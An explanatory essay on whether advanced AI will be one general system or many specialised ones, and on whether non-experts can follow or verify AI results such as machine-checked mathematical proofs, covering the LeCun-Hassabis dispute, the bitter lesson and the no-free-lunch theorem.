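# Whether advanced AI will be one general intelligence or many specialised systems that humans cannot follow

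## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many kinds of task they can do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A single language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can write software, prove theorems and draft letters. Researchers disagree about whether the most capable future systems will be specialised or general, and about how well people will be able to understand what those systems produce.

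Those two disagreements are separate, though easily confused. The first is about form, and asks whether advanced AI will be a single general system, a set of separate specialists, or an assembly of specialists that between them cover many fields. The second is about whether a generalist human, meaning an educated person with no training in the relevant field, could follow the machines' results or at least check them. Settling the first would not settle the second, because a single general system might produce work that anyone could understand, and a narrow tool might produce results that baffle even its builders.

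### General systems, specialised systems and foundation models

A general system is one trained AI system that performs well across many unrelated domains. A model that sends different queries to different parts of its own network still counts as one general system if its developers trained the whole network together. A specialised system is one that its developers built or tuned for a narrow domain, and it is weak or useless outside that domain. An assembly of specialists joins several specialised systems so that together they cover many domains.

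It is less clear how many domains count as "many". A widely used scheme of levels by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind measures performance and generality separately. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A system can therefore be general at a low threshold and narrow at a high one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use five levels of breadth, the highest being the entire range of human cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues offer only "narrow" and "general". The objection seems fair, because a system that handles law and programming well but cannot read a floor plan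 doesn't fit either category well. It makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree.

Much of the debate uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed meaning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it for systems that perform at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed people across virtually all domains, which excludes AlphaFold because it works only on proteins. They also expect real systems to be uneven, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a general system need not be equally good at everything.

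"Foundation model" describes how a model is trained, and does not mean the same as "general system". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid how unfinished such a model is. In their account, it is a common base from which people build many task-specific models. A foundation model can therefore serve as a general system with little change, or become a specialised one if a company tunes it heavily for a task such as reading X-rays. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) tries to turn the definition into a two-part test of how broad a model's training data is and how many uses the model has. A large collection of web text counts as broad, unlike a set of weather records, and a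 language model counts as having many uses, unlike a model that only generates music. The paper admits that both criteria may be too vague for a regulation.

### General is not universal

Some technical writing uses "general" and "universal" as synonyms. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general, or universal, if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. This is a far stronger property than performing well across many domains, and he concludes that humans do not have it. Legg and Hutter (2007) give a formula for the strict version of this property in *Universal Intelligence*.

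Their set-up has an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess fits this scheme, as does guessing coin tosses for money, and with some imagination so does almost any task. Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

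π is the agent and μ is an environment. V, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting as a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

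The measure gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other. A trivial program scores higher. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, then takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They are less sure how a human would score overall, since much of the brain serves the particular senses that humans have.

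Every agent gets a score on this scale. Universal intelligence in the full sense, the ability to do well in every computable environment, is at the top, where Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI sits. AIXI earns the highest weighted average reward across these environments, though not the highest possible reward in each one. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Real systems can at most approach it from below, as Genewein and colleagues put it. So no finite system is universal, but this leaves open how general a finite system can be.

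### Doing many tasks and learning them

Definitions of AGI also differ over whether a system must already be able to do many tasks or only be able to learn them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the well-known definitions along two axes. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has disputed with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether human intelligence is general at all. Their capability axis separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. Their scope axis sets which tasks count:

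- anything
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything humans can do that is important

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it can do and has the narrowest scope, covering systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues also define AGI by what it can do, requiring it to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, an AI researcher, focuses on learning and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without the system gaining any general capacity to reason. Goldfeder and colleagues also focus on learning, and measure their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" by how fast it learns. It can adapt to exceed humans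 at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot.

Legg and Hutter are harder to place. An agent in their scheme starts without knowing which environment it faces, so it has to learn in order to score. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore do not seem quite right to fault them for stressing ability over adaptability. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, call AIXI a learning algorithm and say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the finished model.

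The choice between doing and learning changes how one counts systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and the method produced a separately trained player for each game. AlphaZero is therefore one system covering three games if we count methods, or three specialists if we count trained players. The second count is closer to the classification by Morris and colleagues, whose table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow. A general system is one trained system, so a method that can learn anything but produces a new specialist each time does not qualify, though a single system that kept learning new fields and retained the old ones would.

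### Following a solution and checking it

A person follows a solution if they understand why it works well enough to say when it would fail. Checking a solution means establishing that it is correct, which a person can do without following it.

A patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure can measure her pressure at home over some weeks and confirm that the drug works without knowing why. Her readings might be luck, but a trial that gives half the patients a dummy pill deals with that, and it doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism either. Knowing the mechanism matters when circumstances change. If she starts a second medicine, she cannot say whether the tablets will go on working, though a pharmacologist probably can.

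Mathematics now has an extreme case of AI work that people can verify but do not yet fully understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean is a programming language that lets a small, strict program verify each logical step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore known to be correct, but Alpöge admits that he does not understand all of its arguments,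 according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands it.

A person can also feel that they are following an argument that nobody has checked. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warns in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI-written proofs "will always look convincing", right or wrong. The argument that people read may also differ from the one that a machine checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the machine-checked Lean code did not correspond to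 the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a sound solution, but a mathematician who had worked through the paper would not have been following the argument that was checked.

Whether someone can follow a result depends on what they already know. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that mathematicians in one branch can often barely understand the abstracts of papers in another. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. An expert in one field is a generalist human in another, and much human work is already beyond the generalist. How much an explanation can help depends on common ground, which is the knowledge that two parties share and that each knows the other has.

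### Four cases

Real systems fill all four combinations of form and followability.

| | A generalist human can follow the result | A generalist human cannot follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| General system | Claude solving a school algebra problem line by line | Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Specialised system | A noughts-and-crosses program that tries every continuation | AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape |

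The noughts-and-crosses program looks through every way the game could go and picks a move from which it cannot lose. Anyone who knows the rules can follow this, and can see that it would fail on a much larger board because there would be too many continuations to try. A pocket calculator is even simpler, but Morris and colleagues do not class calculator software as AI. A lay reader can look at the protein shape AlphaFold predicts but cannot say why the network arrived at it or which proteins it would get wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that AlphaFold and the company's game-playing systems appear to work substantially differently from humans. Biologists can still check a prediction by measuring the protein's structure in a laboratory.

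Claude appears in both columns because whether a result can be followed depends on the result and the reader. The same model can produce a page of algebra that a schoolchild understands and a proof that its own author cannot follow. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping program does not belong in the general and followable cell, because although a few sentences describe it completely, it does too badly at hard tasks to count as general.

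A result can also move from one column towards the other. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and some weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The shorter version helps number theorists much more than it helps a generalist. The table shows that form does not decide followability, but because both examples in the followable column are easy problems, it does not show that hard problems have solutions a generalist could follow.

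### Who could oversee such systems

If generalists such as judges or hospital managers can follow a result, they can weigh it directly and object to it for their own reasons. If people can only check it, whoever designs the check and decides what it must establish gains much of the control. If they can do neither, they have to trust the developer or another machine. Oversight also depends on the form AI takes. Overseers of a single general system would need to draw on expertise from every field in which people use it, while overseers of a specialised system need expertise mainly in its field. Bommasani and colleagues point out that when many systems share one foundation model, they all inherit its defects.

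## The case that one general system will do most things

People who hold this view expect a single trained system to be at or near the top in most fields that matter to people, with specialised systems still used in a few niches. The system wouldn't need to have universal intelligence or beat every specialist at everything. But the view assumes that a finite mind can be general, and in December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether that is possible.

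### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His example was chess, where searching widely through the possible continuations requires holding more positions in memory than humans can, so machines beat us easily, though robots still cannot do what any cat can do.

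Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He based his argument on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation a real computer can. Hassabis wrote that brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the data it learns from, which is how he reads the no-free-lunch theorem. He also conceded that Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, may not play optimal chess. He was more impressed that humans invented chess and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

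Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun replied in the paper on "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which he co-wrote. In it, Goldfeder and colleagues deny conflating general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say Hassabis seems to define general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources, and that humans have neither that nor universal intelligence. They doubt that brains approximate Turing machines but think it would hardly matter if brains did, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people don't notice this limit because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

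Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that humans can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of remarkable things, and they call it a legitimate question whether Turing-completeness matters for defining intelligence. Both sides therefore agree that real minds have limits and can learn a great deal.

Both main arguments prove less than they seem to. An ordinary laptop approximates a Turing machine at least as well as a brain does, yet it learns nothing until someone writes a program that learns. Hassabis's point shows that a general system could in principle learn any computable task, but not that it could learn each one fast enough to be useful.

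LeCun's sliver has the opposite problem, because it is measured against all possible rules, useful or not. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2^20 ways, or 1,048,576, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for turning those facts into a yes or a no, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. A mind could fail at nearly every one and still be good at medicine, law and plumbing. The forecast depends on how well one finite system can cover the tasks that people want done, and the theory of computation doesn't settle that.

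A month later neither man thought that existing systems had got there. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis called them "nowhere near" AGI, by which he means all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He listed what was missing:

- learning from a few examples
- learning continuously
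- better long-term memory
- better reasoning and planning

LeCun said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, because language is easy compared with the physical world. His new company, AMI Labs, trains models on video so that they can predict the consequences of actions. His objection is to how systems are trained, and it doesn't rule out a single general system trained differently. Google researchers have since reported progress on part of Hassabis's list. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the company's Gemini models, says that reasoning keeps getting more general, though he agrees that models still can't learn from experience.

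### Why one system might win

Different jobs require many of the same skills. A contract lawyer, a nurse and a software tester all read instructions, keep track of who said what, notice when two statements conflict and do a little arithmetic. A system that has learned these skills for one job may not have to relearn them for the next. If so, developers who build a separate system for every field have to teach each one the same skills.

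A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are n domains, that the part of the learning they share costs S, and that the part peculiar to each domain costs c. Then:

separate systems cost n(S + c)

one general system costs S + nc

If each of 100 domains needs a shared part that takes S = 10 units of effort to build and a specific part that takes c = 1, separate systems take 100 × 11 = 1,100 units. A general system needs the shared part only once, so it takes 10 + 100 = 110 units, a tenth as much. The advantage grows with the number of domains, but it can never exceed a factor of (S + c)/c, which is 11 here.

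The saving depends heavily on how much the domains share. If the shared part costs 1 and each specific part costs 10, the separate systems still cost 1,100 but the general one costs 1,001, a saving of only 9%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured S and c for the economy as a whole.

The calculation is a strong argument against building every specialist from scratch, but it does not show whether one general system is better than a family of specialists with a common base. A company could train one foundation model for 10 and then tune 100 specialists from it for 1 each, which again comes to 110. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI to specialise, also favour acquiring generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels.

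Problems that cross domains are a better reason to prefer the single system. Suppose a hospital wants to use patient records to predict who will miss an appointment. It has to answer questions about statistics, privacy law and how its clinics run, and each answer affects the others. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody could build a specialist for every combination. A general system has all three of the hospital's fields available at once. Separate specialists could also take on the problem, but someone or something would have to divide it up and pass the pieces around, and the legal specialist might never receive the statistical detail that makes the plan unlawful.

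### The bitter lesson

Supporters of this view often appeal to the history of AI, and especially to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that use more and more computation. In his account, researchers kept building their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods with far more computing power overtook theirs. The simpler methods kept improving because computation kept getting cheaper.

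The first example in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, using programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, systems programmed with facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks that had very little knowledge built in.

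Sutton's lesson is about methods, though people often cite it as if it were about systems. The winners in chess and Go were as narrow as the programs they replaced, and the chess machine ran on special hardware. His history undermines the hope that writing human expertise into specialised systems will give them a lasting lead. It doesn't count against a specialised system that gets its edge from learning on more data from its own field. Anyone who uses the lesson to argue for one general system has to add that the same training run can serve many fields at once.

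### How language models displaced language software

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, used to build different software for different tasks, such as translating or answering questions. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about what happened to that work.

In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls one of its inventors telling academics, almost as a provocation, how little knowledge of language had gone into the design. Google's BERT, a transformer released in October 2018, broke records on many language tasks, and researchers dropped a lot of projects. BERT was still only partly general, because developers usually trained it further for each task, producing a separate model each time.

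GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, mostly did away with that step. Nazneen Rajani, who now runs Collinear AI, remembers that users could describe a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried the model on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations, and thought that with it he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford used logic questions to try to show that the model was a party trick, and had to tell his group that he had failed. The model was still far from reliable. Yejin Choi, also at Stanford, judged its common-sense knowledge about two-thirds good, where GPT-2's had been close to useless.

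ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says many of the problems his colleagues worked on disappeared in a day, and Thomas McCoy of Yale says ChatGPT wiped out entire types of research.

These are recollections, and they describe what academics found worth studying, which is not quite the same as what companies kept using. Even so, this is the best historical precedent for the view, because a single trained system replaced many specialised ones. Its weakness is that the tasks were closely related. Summarising a text and answering questions about it have a lot in common, and it was less obvious that one model could also operate a computer or do research mathematics.

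### How broad the leading models are now

By late 2026 one model could do those things too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September, reports results in fields that would once have needed separate software. The table compares some of these results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
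| Analysing software without its source code | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Office work | AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Biology | GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Reading sheet music | OpenScore String Quartets | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The newer model did better in every row, though the percentages are not comparable between rows because some tests are much harder than others. It has also produced new mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access, tried the model on every practical task its staff could think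 of, and judged it a fully capable AI engineer.

This breadth is impressive, but it does not show that general systems beat specialised ones. OpenAI compared Astra only with other general models. It also says it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, so the gains there need not have come from anything shared with mathematics. In the terms of the calculation above, OpenAI may be paying c for each field in turn. The result would still be one general system, and it might still be the cheapest way to cover those fields, but its breadth would depend on someone choosing to pay for each new one.

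### Whether human-level generality is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego they spent a year discussing the question.

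They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within each. They drop requirements that no individual person meets. In their view, general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human brain does or exceed human ability.

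Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the kind a Turing test measures. In one such test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They argue that language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

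Philosophers replied within hours in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone, but it matters less for forecasting which systems will do the work. Daniel Story's objection matters more for that forecast. He points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Their argument therefore covers what a person could do through a keyboard, but not physical work such as plumbing. Kenny Easwaran quotes a passage in which they set aside the view that nobody, including humans, has general intelligence. LeCun holds that view, so they have not answered him.

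Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of it, particularly when developers train on material that resembles the tests. They cite an experiment in which language models often matched people's final ratings of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where people saw mixed evidence and withheld judgment.

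Recent results have weakened some of their arguments. They said that the models' mathematical successes came mostly from recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. OpenAI has since used Astra to improve a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on large gaps between primes. ARC-AGI-3 now directly tests how systems handle unfamiliar situations by counting the actions they need in environments they have not seen before. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The worry about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a system can sometimes perform brilliantly and still fail to hold back when it should.

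If Chen and colleagues are right, a finite system can be about as general as an educated person, so generality is possible. But their standard is what individual humans can do, and a system could meet that standard in every field even if a specialist did better in each one.

### What the view has to assume

The case therefore also assumes that a system covering many fields can perform nearly as well in each as a specialised system would. A hospital that wants to find tumours on scans will not care whether its software can also draft contracts. It will buy a specialised system if that system finds noticeably more tumours at an affordable price. If the same happens in most fields, the general system will be used only where nobody has built a specialised one.

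The calculation above left out interference between fields. Suppose every pair of fields interferes slightly, and repairing the damage adds 0.2 per pair. With 100 fields, the 4,950 pairs add 990 to the general system's 110, bringing it to 1,100, the same as the separate systems. With only ten fields, the same penalty adds 9, and the general system is still far lower, at 29 against 110. Interference may well not work like this, and it may affect only a few fields. But a penalty that matters little in a system covering ten fields could wipe out the general system's advantage in one covering hundreds.

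Programming contests are a small test of whether one general system can do most things, and the results so far are mixed. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2025) found that more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer brought OpenAI's reasoning models close to the best human competitors. The same kind of step-by-step reasoning also helped with ordinary software engineering, as supporters of general systems would hope.

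*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how its developers went further by specialising. The more general of their models scored 304 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics without reinforcement learning on code, and 502 after five rounds of correcting its own answers. The developers judged this model insufficient and used what they had learned to build a model and a procedure specifically for the 2026 contest. That system passed the highest human score. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from specialising, since self-correction had already added almost 200 points to the general model's score.

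## The case that specialised systems will win

A developer with a fixed budget will usually get better results in one field by spending it all there than by spreading it over fifty. Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation on that idea. They expect the best system in each important field to be one that specialises in it, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. They think generality reduces performance, though they don't consider it bad in itself, and they expect people to choose specialised systems where performance matters.

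### Whether people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues start from LeCun's view that human intelligence is itself specialised. They trace this to evolution, which shaped people to survive in the physical world, not to play chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. They think humans adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

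The Carlsen example shows that a narrow machine can beat a broader mind at one task, which few people dispute, but it doesn't show that the broader mind is narrow. Human specialisation also has causes that software may not share. Few surgeons are also structural engineers, mainly because each job takes years to learn and nobody can copy an engineer's training into a surgeon's head. A company, however, can train a model for longer, on more machines, and copy the result as often as it likes.

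The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus from least to most intelligent, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly adds that no designer can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialised one. He points out that machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at all three.

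Kelly claims that intelligence has many dimensions and that a system must trade some abilities off against others, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose one system scores 4, 7 and 5 on three unrelated abilities and another scores 6, 9 and 8. No single number captures either system, but the second is better at all three abilities. Something like this happened when GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on tests as different as biology and reading sheet music. Kelly's forecast depends on the trade-off, which he offers as an engineering maxim without measuring it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also argues against the idea of a straight line from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence. It takes up Schneider's notion of "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Such uneven capability is compatible with either one general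 intelligence or many specialised systems.

### Where a trade-off might come from

Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to expect specialised systems to win. The simplest is that resources are finite. If a developer divides a budget E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. This rules out a system that is good at infinitely many tasks, but no developer is trying to sell such a system. For a finite list of tasks, the argument works only if the specialist and the generalist have the same budget. A protein laboratory with 1 unit may lose to a general developer that divides 200 units equally among 100 fields, because the general developer still puts 2 units into proteins, and some of its work in other fields may help as well.

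They find the same pattern in biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal set for any one of them. They argue that markets select in a similar way, and that buyers will pass over AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for the job. The analogy is reasonable, but specialists tend to do best where conditions stay the same, and some generalists, such as rats and crows, have done very well.

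The difficulty of planning also favours specialised systems. Much of what people mean by "doing anything" is working out which actions lead to a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Tom Bylander that this is intractable in the worst case, even in a very simplified world made up of facts that are either true or false. Forty such facts allow just over a trillion situations, and every extra fact doubles the number. A planner built for one kind of problem can ignore most of these situations.

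But narrow jobs can also take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van with many stops is one such job, so companies settle for a good route. A general system can do the same, and it can use a shortcut designed for vans once it recognises that the problem is about vans. Goldfeder and colleagues say that planning is possible in practice. They argue that there is no reason to expect breadth to take little computation, and the worst-case results support that much.

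### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical part of their case is the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often summarise as "no algorithm is best for every problem". David Wolpert proved the version for learning in the 1990s, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. In its simplest form there are N possible inputs, and a rule gives each of them a label, 0 or 1. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for some of the inputs and guesses the others. Its error is the share of the unseen inputs that it gets wrong. The theorem states that, for any algorithm A,

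(1/2^N) · Σ error(A, f) = 1/2

where the sum runs over all 2^N possible rules f. If every rule counts equally, all algorithms do exactly as well as tossing a coin.

An example with three inputs shows why. Each input is labelled 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Suppose the algorithm learns that the first input has label 0 and the second has label 1. Only two of the eight rules fit, and they give the third input different labels, so any guess is right for one rule and wrong for the other. The same is true whichever labels the first two inputs have. The table shows this for two simple algorithms. "Copy" guesses that the third label is the same as the second, and "flip" guesses that it is different.

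| True labels of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight. This has an odd consequence for scientists, who often choose between methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, they would do just as well by keeping the worst, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

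Real problems are not a random draw from all possible problems, though. Suppose the world never produces the two rules in which the label switches and then switches back (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1). Copy is now right for four of the remaining six rules and flip for only two. This small amount of structure gives copy an advantage in medicine, engineering or any other field that shares it. But if the missing rules were 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 instead, flip would win by four to two, so the better algorithm depends on which structure the world has. Wolpert makes this point against people who dismiss his theorem too quickly. He never recommended treating all problems as equally likely, but knowing that they aren't is not enough to choose an algorithm.

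Further evidence is therefore needed that real fields share structure and that existing algorithms suit it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers some. The researchers measure structure by how far a computer can compress the data, a measure closely related to the K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all randomly chosen ones are incompressible. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, the researchers could prove that the networks' success would carry over to new data. Even language models with random, untrained parameters favoured simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner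 with a preference for simplicity can serve many fields, although people often use the theorem to argue the opposite.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes a version of the theorem that doesn't average over anything. In this version, every learner fails at some learnable task at which another learner succeeds. Pointing out that the world is structured does not refute this result. But the result only rules out a universal learner, and the task at which a general system fails may be one that nobody wants done.

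Neither version of the no-free-lunch argument compares broad systems with narrow ones. A protein specialist needs assumptions about its problems just as a general system does, and if all rules were equally likely it would fail just as badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that many standard learning algorithms have no fixed set of assumptions, because the user supplies a model for each application. One general method can therefore use different assumptions in different fields. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that with the same limited data, a learner with correct assumptions about proteins should beat one that merely prefers simple answers. This advantage for specialists should shrink as data accumulate.

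### Interference and mixture-of-experts models

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and must learn two tasks:

error on task A = (w − 1)²

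error on task B = (w + 1)²

Two separate networks would set w to 1 and −1, with no error. In a shared network, task A pushes w up and task B pushes it down, so it settles at 0, with an error of 1 on each task. A network with two parameters avoids this conflict if it can distinguish the tasks, because it can use one parameter for each. So interference depends on a network's capacity and how well it separates its tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other. They also say that a general system could match a protein specialist if it specialised internally, and they think today's large models already do something like this.

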